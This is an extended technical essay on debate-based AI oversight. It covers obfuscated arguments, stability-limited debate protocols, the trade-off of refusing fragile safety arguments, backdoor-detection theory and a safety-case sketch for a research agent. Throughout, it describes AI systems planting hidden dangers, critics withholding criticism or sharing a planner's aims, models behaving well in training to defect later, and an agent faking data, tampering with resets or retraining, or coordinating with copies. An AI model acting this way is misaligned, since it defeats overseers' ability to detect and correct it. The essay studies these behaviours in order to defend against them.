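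The difference matters when errors come in groups. Suppose that 66 of 99 subclaims are true and the majority decides the verdict. If the estimator gives each true subclaim an independent 10% chance of being false, the majority is overturned less than once in a thousand draws, since 17 of the 66 would have to come out false. But the estimator can instead make 17 randomly chosen true subclaims come out false in 39% of draws, and none in the rest. Each true subclaim still has a 10% chance of being false, but the verdict is now wrong 39% of the time.

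This second estimator's conditional probabilities are very inaccurate. After several subclaims turn out to be false, it predicts that many more will too. The old definition therefore excluded it, which made the argument look far more stable than it was. But the prover can challenge only one subclaim, and gains only from the 10% error on that one. The corrected definition counts every pattern of errors that fits the marginal probabilities, including this estimator's.

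The correction also changed how much error the protocol can tolerate. Under the old definition, ρ had to be below 1, so an error about the subclaims had to shrink before it reached the main claim. The new definition allows the error to grow, fourfold in the majority example, and the rewards grow at the same rate to compensate.

### Letting the critic reject fragile arguments

In prover-estimator debate, a fragile argument fails because the estimator can doubt it with little penalty. Three months after the correction, Li and colleagues, including the three who found the error, proposed a protocol that explicitly rejects such arguments. The proposer splits the main claim into subclaims and says which are true. The critic then calculates ρ, the main claim's sensitivity to errors in these answers, and the proposer loses at once if ρ is above a set limit.

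If the argument passes, the critic chooses a subclaim at random, without needing to know which ones are false. It gives each subclaim a weight and chooses in proportion to these weights. The weights add up to at most ρ, and any set of errors large enough to overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. If the main claim is false, the critic therefore chooses a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ. After *d* levels, the judge catches the proposer with probability at least 1/ρ^*d*.

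With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance is 1 in 64. Running the debate 300 times raises it to about 99%. If each split has 99 subclaims, the full argument has nearly a million at the bottom level, so running 300 debates is far less work than checking them all.

The software change shows a gap in this rule. If the proposer lists all 1,000 parts at once and claims that every one is harmless, ρ is 1,000 and the critic rejects the argument immediately. If the proposer instead halves the change ten times, each split has a ρ of only 2 and passes a limit of 4. Each run then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a dangerous part, and overseers would need about 4,700 runs to raise that chance to 99%. Overseers therefore have to limit the number of levels as well as the sensitivity of each split, or else be prepared to do the extra runs.

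This protocol is easier to rely on than prover-estimator debate. The critic's instructions stay the same whatever the proposer does, so training does not have to keep adapting the critic to a particular opponent. The guarantee also applies to each claim, not just to the average over many. Wide splits no longer require exponential work, so a 99-way majority is practical.

Overseers may not need a second debater when an argument is stable enough, meaning that its conclusion remains correct even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it are wrong. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) describes a procedure for checking such an argument from a single prover. If the argument can tolerate errors in 1% of the judgements, a false conclusion requires errors in more than 1%, and about 1,400 random checks will miss all of those errors less than one time in a million. An interactive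 proof, in which the prover answers a series of mathematical challenges, confirms that the conclusion follows from the judgements. Unlike debate, the procedure requires the whole computation to be specified in advance.

All these methods accept arguments that fail only if errors are common. When a single hidden error could make an argument fail, they either refuse the argument or search it exhaustively. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound which implies that, if human judgement is treated as a black box, better rules alone cannot remove this choice.

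## How many safe plans a cautious rule would block

A rule that refuses fragile arguments blocks few safe plans if most of them have a stable argument, and many if most do not. In June 2025, soon after the first version of prover-estimator debate appeared, Barnes discussed its significance with Jacob Pfau, a debate researcher at the UK AI Security Institute. Barnes admired the mathematics but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that split claims into subclaims. Pfau asked why, suggesting that Barnes might have known all along that obfuscation threatens only completeness, in which case the result should still change the minds of most people who knew about the problem. Or Barnes might have found the soundness guarantee too weak to matter in practice, since it shows only that a good estimator of modest size exists.

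Barnes replied that obfuscated arguments had always been a completeness problem. The difficulty described in the 2020 post was telling a certain kind of honest argument from a dishonest one. Nothing in the post ruled out soundness, which overseers can get by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. Barnes also doubted that the new protocol handled the post's original examples.

Both therefore accept that refusal can protect overseers. They differ on how much a protocol achieves by protecting them this way. In 2020 Barnes and Christiano wrote that many important decisions cannot be justified with arguments small or robust enough to check. If that is true of plans, a cautious filter will block much of the work people wanted the AI to do.

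### The price in blocked plans

Nobody has measured how many safe plans have only fragile safety arguments, so the numbers here are invented. Suppose an AI submits 10,000 plans, of which 10 would be catastrophic. One team of overseers uses a detector that catches 99% of catastrophic plans and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones. A second team rejects every plan whose safety argument is fragile. This blocks all 10 catastrophic plans, but also the 40% of safe plans that have only fragile safety arguments.

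| | Catastrophic plans stopped (of 10) | Safe plans blocked (of 9,990) | Share of blocked plans that are catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector** | 9.9 on average | About 500 | About 1 in 50 |
| **Refuse fragile arguments** | 10 | About 4,000 | About 1 in 400 |

If the detector catches 99% of catastrophic plans, the strict rule seems hard to justify, since it blocks 3,500 more safe plans and stops an average of only 0.1 more catastrophes. But the 99% figure may not hold for plans with obfuscated arguments. If five of the ten catastrophic plans have such arguments and the detector misses all five, the strict rule stops about five more catastrophes and blocks roughly 700 safe plans for each. Many overseers would accept that to prevent a disaster. The choice depends on how common obfuscation is among dangerous plans as well as on how common fragility is among safe ones.

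Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is a poor guide here. Approving all 10,000 plans would be right 99.9% of the time despite letting through every catastrophic plan, while the strict rule is right about 60% of the time. *When does debate help a weak judge?* avoids a milder form of this problem by reporting macro-F1, a score that weights both kinds of verdict equally even if one is rare. Some procedures make judges more inclined to agree with the proposer, and accuracy alone can hide which kind of mistake results.

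### The pressure to relax the rule

With the strict rule, 399 of every 400 refusals are mistakes. A manager who looks through the refused plans will usually see hundreds of safe ones before coming to a dangerous one, and may not recognise it because its argument has no visible flaw. People can see when an approved plan turns out well, but nobody finds out what a refused plan would have done, so they notice the delays that refusals cause but not the disasters they prevent.

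Overseers would undo this protection if they made exceptions for refused plans that look fine, because plans with obfuscated arguments look fine too. If they waive the rule for a quarter of the refused plans and cannot tell which are dangerous, they will approve an average of 2.5 of the 10 catastrophic plans.

Running more checks is a safer way to relax the rule. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the limit on an argument's sensitivity is adjustable. A higher limit admits more arguments but requires more computation to verify them. With three levels of subclaims, raising the limit from 4 to 10 increases the number of runs needed for a 99% chance of catching a false claim from about 300 to 4,600. Overseers who do the extra runs can approve more safe plans without becoming more likely to approve a dangerous one.

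### When checking can replace refusal

Safety claims are often conjunctions, and a conjunction of *q* subclaims has a stability constant ρ of *q*. Overseers could admit such arguments by setting the limit at *q*, but then neither protocol would save any work. For example, an argument that splits into 10 subclaims at each of six levels has a million subclaims at the bottom. If one of these is false, each run of Li and colleagues' protocol has at least a one-in-a-million chance of catching it. Guaranteeing a 99% chance takes about 4.6 million runs, which is more work than checking every bottom subclaim once.

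Prover-estimator debate does no better. Its theorem guarantees an honest prover an average payoff of only 1/10⁷, which is smaller than one divided by the number of bottom subclaims. The margin η must be even smaller to keep a dishonest prover's gains below that payoff. The theorem's bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², which is then more than 10¹⁴.

These figures are for two particular protocols, but Li and colleagues' lower bound applies to any protocol that treats human judgement as a black box. To keep its probability of error to at most ε, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^*d* answers about what people would say, where *d* is the number of levels. For the million-part conjunction and a 1% error rate, that is 980,000 answers. For an argument of nearly the same size that uses two-thirds majorities, where each claim splits into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, the bound is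 only about 60.

The bound assumes the bottom subclaims are all different questions. If a plan installs the same settings on 1,000 identical machines, one check may cover all of them. The bound also counts the answers the critic predicts for itself. In doubly-efficient debate, a person still judges only the disputed step, so debate can save nearly all the human work on a conjunction even though it saves no machine work.

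So overseers don't have to refuse every fragile argument. If the proposer can write the argument out in full, they can ask for the text and have a critic search it. If proposers could do this for three quarters of the 4,000 blocked plans in the example, the strict rule would block only about 1,000. In 2020, a commenter suggested that both debaters write out their arguments in full, and Barnes replied that this was close to how debate would probably run in practice.

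A complete search helps only if people can judge each step with confidence. One of the honest physics arguments from 2020 would have had more than 60 subclaims when complete, few enough to read. But if a judge is only 99% sure of each of 60 steps, and the possible errors are independent, the chance that all 60 are right is about 55%. For 1,000 steps at 99.9% each, it is about 37%. Li and colleagues consider a limit on sensitivity natural because an argument that rests on imprecise human judgements should not collapse when one of them changes. Some of the 4,000 blocked plans would be safe, but overseers would have had no good reason to believe they were.

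### Building a stable case for safety

The proposer may be able to find a more robust argument for the same plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a proposer defending a software change could supply many tests. No single test would convince the estimator, but together they could make it likely that the code behaves as intended. Such tests are reasonable evidence that a payroll program pays the right amounts, but much weaker evidence that it has no backdoor triggered only by a secret signal.

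The first version of their paper contained a more general method, based on John von Neumann's 1956 work on building reliable circuits from unreliable parts. The proposer finds several independent pieces of evidence for each judgement in the argument and replaces the judgement with a majority vote among them. At each higher level, the proposer makes several copies of the supporting argument, gives each copy fresh evidence, and takes another vote.

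Voting works well if the errors are independent. Suppose nine inspectors each have a 10% chance of wrongly declaring a component harmless. If their mistakes are unrelated, a majority is wrong less than one time in a thousand, but if all nine rely on the same faulty manual, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single inspector. Voting also needs a lot of evidence. With nine copies at each of three levels, every original judgement needs 9³ = 729 independent pieces.

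The independence of evidence is hard to establish, because each piece has to remain reliable whatever the others show. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that overseers cannot confirm this by asking people more questions of the same kind. They need to know how the evidence came about, for example whether two test reports depend on the same simulator. AI reviewers may be less independent than they seem. A contributor to the discussion of *When does debate help a weak judge?* suggested that a critic from the same model family as the judge might miss the same errors, and that critics from other families might raise different objections.

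Wrongly assuming that pieces of evidence are independent also endangers soundness, which instability alone does not. Overseers who replace a judgement with a vote rely on the two giving the same answer. If the pieces of evidence fail together, the overseers can approve a dangerous plan. Brown-Cohen and colleagues left open how a judge could tell whether the evidence is independent.

The method also relied on the faulty definition of stability. Under the corrected definition, voting doesn't make a conjunction more stable, because a group of errors in one component is enough to overturn the conclusion. Suppose a plan is safe only if all ten of its components are harmless, and a majority of nine pieces of evidence decides whether each component is. The estimator can pick one component at random and make five of its nine pieces, also chosen at random, come out false. Its probability for each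 piece is then off by only 1/10 × 5/9 = 1/18, but the verdict is always wrong, so ρ is at least 18, compared with 10 without the votes.

Another option is to change the plan so that its safety no longer depends on every part. Suppose operators have nine separate ways to shut down the new software, and any one of them would prevent a catastrophe if it worked. The claim that at least one method works is false only if all nine fail, so ρ is 1 and testing any one of them would expose a false claim. This does not require the methods to be independent. The debaters may still disagree about whether one working method is enough, since the software might do its damage before anyone uses it, but that question is much narrower than whether each of 1,000 parts is harmless.

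There is little evidence about how often real arguments are stable. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) tests a related checking method on majority votes over partial views of handwritten digits. The experiment used 50 images chosen because the votes on them were robust, and the paper warns that other images and more complex tasks may not meet this condition. It also notes that a checker could estimate such a majority by sampling the views without an AI's help, so the argument in this experiment is stable enough that an AI prover is hardly needed.

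Pfau proposed testing harder cases with questions such as whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another. The debaters can see the textbook's proof, but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can describe a different proof that is also correct, so the honest debater has to argue about which proof a textbook writer would find natural. Pfau was unsure what would count as independent evidence in such a debate. The same difficulty would arise for a plan whose safety depends on an expert's sense of how people will react to it.

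In the same discussion, another participant gave the question of whether the largest human is male as an example of an unstable question. If a random man is slightly more likely than not to be larger than a random woman, the largest of several billion people is probably a man. If that chance were slightly below half, the largest would probably be a woman, so a tiny error about ordinary people can reverse the answer about the most extreme one. Questions about catastrophes often concern extremes too, such as the worst of a million interactions between a program and its users.

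### Obfuscated false alarms

The safe plans discussed so far failed because the arguments for them were too weak. A dishonest critic could also attack a safe plan with an obfuscated argument. The critic might claim that a software update will slow down the logging service, that the delay will hide a fault, that the fault will spread to the backups, and so on through 1,000 plausible steps to the loss of the whole system. One step is false, but neither debater can identify it. The proposer may have good reason to believe the plan is safe and still be unable to refute the argument.

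Barnes and Christiano described a simpler version of the problem, in which a dishonest debater says that a sound argument contains a flaw without saying where. In the factoring example, the debater who denies that RSA-2048 has factors can say this about the honest proof of the primality test. An honest debater facing an obfuscated argument has to say much the same thing, so the judge cannot ignore such statements.

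Rules that let an unrefuted objection block a plan are the most prone to false alarms. Rules that have the judge pick the more convincing of two cases are also prone to them, because a long case for danger can look as good as an honest case for safety. The newer protocols make it much harder for a dishonest critic to block a safe plan. In prover-estimator debate, an honest prover with a stable argument comes out ahead on average. In Li and colleagues' protocol, a proposer who answers correctly and stays within the limit always wins, whatever the critic does. A dishonest critic can therefore block only plans that lack a stable argument, and the strict rule blocks those anyway.

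But these protocols also give an honest critic no way to present separate evidence of danger, such as a simulation that the judge could rerun. Overseers could allow a second debate, under the same limit on sensitivity, in which the critic defends the claim that the plan is catastrophic. A critic with a short demonstration could then win, while the 1,000-step story about the logging service would be too fragile to win.

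Critics may also learn to raise false alarms when nobody can answer them. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, posted in May 2026, discusses a research project in which critics trained by reinforcement learning held back their most valuable criticism until the final turn. The post proposes two rules from American competitive debating: debaters may not introduce new arguments in their closing speeches, and the side with the burden of proof speaks last. A cautious safety filter puts that burden on the proposer, so the proposer would speak last.

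Banning late arguments is risky for a safety filter because a critic might find a real backdoor just before the debate ends. Ethan Elasky, a former competitive debater who works on AI debate, pointed out in a reply that the 2020 rules already offered an alternative: a proposer could give up a small part of its score to answer a last-minute objection. For free-form debates, Elasky suggested requiring the critic to raise each objection at the first opportunity, and said both sides could write their speeches simultaneously. David Africa, another former debater, cautioned that extra roles and rules make a protocol harder to analyse and may weaken the benefit of training a model against itself.

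Elasky also noted that a critic has no reason to concede unless the rules reward concessions. This matters a great deal when catastrophes are rare. In the example with 10,000 plans, 99.9% of the critic's training debates would be about safe plans, where a critic rewarded only for winning could win only by raising a false alarm. A reward for conceding would discourage false alarms, but if the reward is too large, the critic may also concede when it suspects a danger it cannot locate.

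## Whether the critic knows what the planner knows

A critic may fail to locate a danger because nobody could, or because the planner, the AI that made the plan, knows something the critic doesn't. The judge can't tell which is true, since the critic can't point to the danger in either case. But the two cases need different remedies, and people disagree about catastrophe flagging partly because they have different cases in mind.

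### Three kinds of danger

In the software change, one of 1,000 parts takes control away from the operators. The planner may have written that part on purpose (a planted danger). It may have learned from trials that the change leaves the operators without control, but not which part is responsible (an unlocated danger). Or it may not know that anything is wrong (an unforeseen danger).

| Danger | What the planner knows | What a critic with the same knowledge can do |
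|---|---|---|
| **Planted** | The plan is harmful, and where | Name the dangerous part |
| **Unlocated** | The plan is harmful, but not where | Warn that there is a danger somewhere |
| **Unforeseen** | Nothing | Search, with no reason to expect a danger |

Only unlocated dangers match the 2020 problem exactly. If the danger is planted, the planner knows where the flaw is, and Barnes and Christiano set unforeseen dangers aside as a matter of incompetence. An unforeseen catastrophe does just as much damage, but debate can help with it only by giving the critic a reason to look hard for it.

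A planner that wants to cause harm and expects the critic to share its knowledge might also turn a planted danger into an unlocated one. It could simulate thousands of versions of a plan and submit one that had the harmful result, without examining how that version works. The planner would then not know where the danger is, so the critic could not learn the location from it. But the planner would still know the simulation results, and a critic with the records could ask the judge to rerun the simulations.

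### Why a copy should be able to find a planted danger

To cause harm deliberately, a planner has to work out what its plan will do. If the critic is a copy of the planner, it should be able to work this out too, and it earns a reward for telling the judge.

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post on prover-estimator debate, Gurkenglas asked what happens when the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator doesn't. Irving replied that the protocol assumes both have the same heuristics, which in practice means they are the same model or similar ones. Gurkenglas had not seen this stated anywhere. Irving said the researchers had taken it for granted for years, and was surprised that the word "heuristic" was not in the paper. In Irving's view, a prover shouldn't be able to hide things from a similar estimator that can see either the prover's thoughts or its context (the material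 it is working from). Any protocol of this type needs some guarantee that "B knows what A knows", where A is the prover and B is the estimator.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues build this guarantee into their theorem by letting the estimator use the prover's strategy in its calculations. Suppose the estimator lacked this access. The prover knows that part 7 of a ten-part plan is the dangerous one, but the estimator knows only that one of the ten is dangerous, so it gives each a 10% chance. The prover can then pick any other part, correctly say that 10% is too high, and collect a reward.

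But the estimator can first run the prover's strategy to see which part it would pick. If it would pick part 3, the estimator lowers its figure for part 3, shifts the doubt to the other parts, and runs the strategy again. The prover might now pick part 5, then perhaps part 1. Eventually nearly all the doubt rests on part 7, the dangerous part, because the prover keeps avoiding it. To keep the location secret, the prover would have to choose parts as if it didn't know, and it would then gain no advantage from knowing. The soundness proof uses similar corrections, guided by the true answers.

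Christiano has described a simpler arrangement with a similar aim. A single network has two outputs, a planner that proposes actions and a supervisor that answers questions about them. Developers reward the planner according to how highly people, with AI help, rate the consequences of its plans, and they reward the supervisor for accurate answers. Both see the same data, so if the planner consults a calculator, the supervisor also sees the result. Anyone who expects such a planner to learn how to disempower humanity therefore has to explain why the supervisor would not learn to recognise plans for doing so.

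Christiano named two main ways the arrangement could fail. People's evaluations may not be good enough, or the model may earn high rewards in training only so that it can pursue its own aims later. His research concerned a less obvious problem, in which the planner implicitly understands the consequences of a plan but the supervisor doesn't use that understanding when it answers questions. This can happen even if the two share a network, because each output may use only part of what the network has learned.

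An AI also falls short of what the completeness half of the theorem requires of a prover if it can tell that a plan is dangerous but can't answer the questions about the plan's parts that would locate the danger.

Equal knowledge is necessary for debate to catch planted dangers, but it is not sufficient, because a copy of the planner may also share its aims. If the planner aims to cause harm, its copy may too, and may not point out a danger it could easily identify. Debate relies on training to make the critic put winning ahead of that aim.

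### Stronger planners and private information

Irving accepts that the guarantee fails if the prover is a much stronger or very different model. Such a prover could find arguments that it can navigate but the estimator can't defend against.

Overseers may still prefer a weaker critic because they find it easier to trust, as ARC does in its proposal for a catastrophe detector. A weaker model is less likely to be plotting anything, but it is also more likely to miss what the planner is doing. A copy of the planner knows most of what the planner knows but may share its aims.

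Experiments suggest that weaker overseers do succeed less often. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) summarises a 2025 study of four oversight games: debate, the party game Mafia, a contest over backdoors in code, and wargames. The study measured the players' strength with Elo ratings, as in chess. At the same gap in ratings, the overseer succeeded most often in debate, but its success rate fell in all four games as the system it oversaw grew stronger. These results don't show how much of the decline occurred because the overseer lacked knowledge and how much because it was outargued.

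Even two identical models can know different things if one has seen more. Suppose the planner has spent a month working inside a company's computer systems, reading logs and running hundreds of tests, and has learned which alarms no longer work. A critic that sees only the finished plan may think it harmless to turn off one alarm because it doesn't know that another is already broken.

Overseers can narrow this gap by giving the critic everything the planner saw and wrote, including failed tests and abandoned drafts. The gap is the easiest of the limits to fix, at least for information that leaves a record. Sharing records doesn't help much if the planner did the important reasoning without writing it down. The critic would then have to read the planner's internal workings.

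### Knowledge without an argument

Barnes and Christiano start from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and learning patterns from data. Debate checks the first kind of knowledge. A model that learns to translate without seeing any translations, an example Barnes takes from Christiano, has the second kind.

Suppose a plan includes a message ordering a power station to switch off its cooling, written in a language that both debaters can read but no human can. The critic points to the message and translates it correctly, but the planner offers a harmless translation. The judge cannot check either translation, so the critic may lose even though it knows what the message does.

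Equal knowledge doesn't help here, because the critic already knows everything it needs to. The judge needs other evidence, such as a simulation of what the power station does when it receives the message. Real plans will rarely depend on an unknown language, but a similar problem could arise if an AI had learned to predict how a financial market or a group of people would react but couldn't explain its predictions.

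### Barnes's test

When a critic finds no flaw in a plan, the judge wants to know whether the critic would have found a flaw if the plan had one. In 2025, Barnes proposed that researchers look for a protocol that can determine this. Barnes calls an argument "not obfuscatable" if the debaters could easily identify a branch that contains a flaw.

The test is whether the debaters would notice a flaw if the argument had one, so it applies to sound arguments too. The proof behind a primality test passes, because mathematicians have concepts they can use to judge quickly whether a proposed lemma is right. The claim that a huge number has no factors in some range fails, because the debaters have no comparable way to tell which range contains a factor.

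A protocol that could apply this test would let overseers approve more safe plans, because they could accept a fragile argument whenever the debaters would immediately spot any error in it.

The judge has to find out what the debaters would notice, and this is difficult. Barnes and Christiano pointed out in 2020 that a model may be able to find any flaw in an argument but be unable to convince the judge that it can. The debaters' assurances are weak evidence, since a dishonest proposer would also say that its argument was easy to check.

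Overseers could instead test the critic on problems whose answers they know, much as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes that the critic should test the proposer. They could take 100 copies of a software change that they believe to be safe, put a different known danger in each, and ask the critic to find them. If it finds all 100, they can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 3% of dangers like these. Now suppose that a new change has a 10% chance of being catastrophic and the critic finds nothing. If the critic misses 3% of dangers and never raises a false alarm, the chance that the change is catastrophic falls to

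0.1 × 0.03 / (0.1 × 0.03 + 0.9) ≈ 0.3%

The critic could only guess in the earlier debate about the software change, so its failure to find the danger lowered the same 10% only to 9.99%.

The calculation assumes that the real danger is as easy to find as the ones planted in the test. Irving, in *All of Geoffrey Irving's Comments + Replies*, raises this problem for the version in which the critic tests the proposer. If an AI keeps answering "I don't know" to similar problems, this is evidence that it can't answer the current one, but only if the problems are of related difficulty. Irving says researchers don't know how to formalise that similarity in a plausibly useful way. It is fairly easy to make similar factoring problems but much harder to make similar plans. People can plant only the dangers they think of, and a danger that came out of a blind search through thousands of versions may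 look nothing like them.

### What the theory of backdoors adds

A critic that can read the planner's internal workings might seem certain to find a planted danger. Research on backdoors suggests otherwise. A backdoor in this sense is a change that makes a model behave differently on a special input, called the trigger. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study when a defender can detect one, using the following game:

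1. The attacker picks a function *f* that answers yes or no to every input, from a class of functions that the defender knows. The attacker also picks how likely each input is.
2. A random draw from these inputs determines the trigger.
3. The attacker picks a second function *f*\* from the same class. It must disagree with *f* on the trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

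The defender sees a complete description of the function. The trigger has to be random because an attacker who could choose it would take two functions that differ on one input and call either one the original. The defender could then do no better than guess at random.

If the defender has unlimited computing power, the result depends on how flexible the class of functions is. The usual measure is the VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a function for every possible pattern of answers. The defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

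max(1/2, 1 − Θ(*d*ε))

where Θ(*d*ε) means a quantity that grows in proportion to *d*ε, up to constant factors. The defender is therefore nearly certain to win if ε is much smaller than 1/*d*.

To win, the defender trains several new models on small random samples of the suspect function's answers and has them vote on the right answer for the input it was given. If the majority disagrees with the suspect function, the defender rejects the input. This works because a small sample will probably contain none of the altered answers, so the new models mostly imitate the original function. For a VC dimension of 1,000 and a backdoor that affects one input in a million, samples of about 200,000 answers let the defender win roughly 98.5% of the time, given enough votes.

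This method can take exponentially long. But if an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, an efficient defence also exists, and for some classes, such as decision trees, defence is easier than learning. In a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about an input leads to an endpoint that gives the answer. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to count the questions used for the input at hand. It takes many questions to single out a rare input, and ordinary inputs seldom need so many. In a tree with 1,000 endpoints, a random input has less than a 0.05% chance of needing more than 20 questions.

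For programs in general, however, Christiano and colleagues prove under certain cryptographic assumptions that no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guess.

This seriously limits what a critic can learn from reading the planner. The defender in the game has the full description of the function and the input on which it might misbehave, and still may not be able to tell whether it does. But the result describes the worst case, and Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise. They do think a trained network could be hard to read in a looser sense.

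The defender may also have more information in practice. According to ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, developers can observe a model's training as well as the finished model, which might make detection feasible even when the model itself is unreadable. The same reasoning supports giving a critic a plan's history as well as the plan itself.

The encouraging results don't carry over easily to an AI that behaves well in training so that it can act against people later. Such an AI chooses when to turn on its developers by reasoning about whether it is still in training, whereas the trigger in the game is drawn at random. New models trained in much the same way may also learn to deceive, in which case their votes would not expose the first one. And because the attacker in the game always knows the trigger, the results apply only to planted dangers, not to dangers that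 no one has located.

Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about defences that examine how a function reached its answer, as the question count does for decision trees. Such a defence might detect the step at which a planner concludes that it is no longer in training. Few defences of this kind exist so far.

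## Whether a low error rate protects against a single disaster

A debate procedure that works well will still give some wrong verdicts. Suppose an AI makes 10,000 decisions, debate checks each of them, and 10 of the verdicts (0.1%) are wrong. If the AI is deciding how to store temporary files, a few programs will run slowly until somebody notices. If it is changing the software that operators use to shut it down, a single error may be enough for them to lose control of it.

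Lowering the error rate gives limited protection when a system makes many decisions. If errors are independent and occur in one in 1,000 decisions, the chance of getting through all 10,000 decisions without one is about 1 in 22,000. Raising that chance to 99% would require an error rate of one in a million, and a system that made ten times as many decisions would need one in ten million. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) makes the same point about AI failures in general, and adds that failures can spread when systems are copied or interact.

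Very low rates are also hard to confirm. Aircraft designers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Confirming that rate with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or roughly 340,000 years, without a failure. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) points out that the figure is a target for the designers' safety argument and that nobody measures it directly. AI researchers cannot easily make a similar argument, because they have no record of past failure rates and no workable list of the ways a system could fail, and because the systems keep changing.

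The alternative is to arrange matters so that a few errors do little harm.

### Low stakes and high stakes

In 2021 Christiano proposed splitting the alignment problem roughly into two parts, low-stakes decisions and catastrophes. When stakes are low, developers don't have to anticipate difficult situations, because they can retrain the AI on them as they arise.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* makes this precise by comparing the AI with an aligned one, meaning one that behaves as people want. The regret is the total value lost by using the actual AI instead. It depends on three quantities:

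- *T* is the number of decisions.
- ρ is the most that one decision can cost, if the AI behaves well from then on. (It is unrelated to the stability constant in the debate protocols, which has the same symbol.)
- *k* is the latency, the number of decisions before developers can train the AI on the result of a given one.

With a perfect training signal, the goal is to keep the regret within O(ρ*k*√*T*), where O means "up to a constant factor". Debate does not give a perfect signal. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, therefore suggest a bound with a second term, where ε′ is the share of cases in which the trained system is wrong:

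O(ρ*k*√*T* + ρε′*T*)

Suppose the worst decision costs $10, the latency is 10 decisions and the error rate is 0.1%. Ignoring the constant factor, the first term comes to $100,000 over a million decisions and the second to $10,000, so the AI loses at most 11 cents per decision on average. Over 100 million decisions, the first term falls to one cent per decision, and it keeps shrinking after that because the AI keeps learning. The second term stays at one cent per decision however long the AI runs, because retraining cannot remove errors that the training signal misses.

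Suppose that one decision could destroy everything of value. Then ρ is the entire value at stake, and the bound exceeds that value almost at once, so it is still true but no longer rules out any outcome.

Even in the low-stakes setting, the bound is not guaranteed for neural networks. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this kind for convex problems, where training cannot get stuck in a poor solution, but training a neural network is not a convex problem. Christiano expects neural networks to behave similarly if training can find an aligned AI about as easily as a misaligned one. He also warns that, even when stakes are low, the situation can deteriorate through many small steps if people do not understand what an AI is doing.

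### An AI researcher that might sabotage its work

A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a given setting. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent is somewhat better than people at this work and might sabotage it, for example by faking data or hiding a bug in code that the company will use.

The company keeps the agent in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, let the agent work for perhaps 12 hours (equivalent to one to two weeks of human labour), take out a research paper and reset the data centre. They use debate to evaluate every action the agent takes, and regularly retrain the agent on the results. The paper then goes through several more debates, and the developers use it only if it passes them all.

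To show that this arrangement is safe, the company would have to defend four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Retraining keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher level, ε, while the agent is in use.
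4. An agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome in this setting.

The first three claims establish a low error rate, and the fourth connects it to safety. For the fourth, Buhl and colleagues pessimistically assume that every error does as much harm as a highly competent adversary could do with it. Under that assumption, the agent is safe only if sabotage takes some number of bad actions, *Z*, and the agent is very unlikely to take that many before the reset.

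Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in a run, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of being bad. If sabotage requires 30 bad actions, the agent has about a one-in-four-million chance of succeeding. If sabotage requires only one, the agent will almost certainly succeed.

These figures depend heavily on errors being independent. An agent that behaves perfectly in 99 runs and takes 1,000 bad actions in the hundredth also has an average error rate of 0.1%. With two runs a day, the company would face such a run about every seven weeks. Retraining during the run could stop the agent, but only if debate recognised the bad actions. The resets are meant to keep sabotage from building up over several runs, but Buhl and colleagues note that the agent might interfere with the resets, or that separate copies might coordinate without communicating because they are the same underlying system.

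In the discussion under the UK AI Security Institute's forum version, one of the authors called the fourth claim the weakest part of the sketch. The agent might persuade people to relax the arrangement or tamper with its own retraining.

### What keeps the error rate low

The first claim needs what Buhl and colleagues call exploration guarantees, which are evidence that the debaters have not avoided strategies that would earn high rewards. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only behaviour that the AI tries. If a critic wants to hide a danger, it can avoid ever mentioning it in training, so it is never rewarded for mentioning it. A critic that is a copy of the planner might do this because, as the previous chapter discussed, it may share the planner's aims.

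Nobody yet knows how to get such guarantees. One idea is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover's reward barely falls, this is some evidence that the prover was not holding back. A commenter on the forum version thought that a complete solution would be nearly as hard as alignment itself. An AI might know a password that people could check but that random exploration would never find. To be sure of getting it, developers would need an AI willing to share anything people can verify, and such an AI would already be largely aligned.

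The second claim needs good human input. Judges' random mistakes mostly average out over training, but systematic ones don't, and the agent can learn to exploit them. Buhl and colleagues expect this to be one of the hardest parts of the case.

The second claim also fails if obfuscated arguments can win. Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and has a simulated human judge all of them, which would take an impossible amount of computation. They hope that this procedure would give true answers and that debate gives nearly the same ones with far less computation. The full procedure checks every step, so it would find the false step in an obfuscated argument. A debate that follows one branch would probably miss it, and the two would then give different answers.

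To prevent this, the sketch relies on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. Irving, who worked on both the sketch and the protocol, later told 80,000 Hours that "we don't have a good solution to this problem." The protocol also lacks cross-examination, so a dishonest prover could use one term in two senses, as happened in the 2020 iceberg debate.

If a question has no stable argument, the protocol in the sketch returns no answer. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the protocol is safe for all questions but useful only for those with stable arguments. This suits a research agent, since the company can usually leave a question unanswered.

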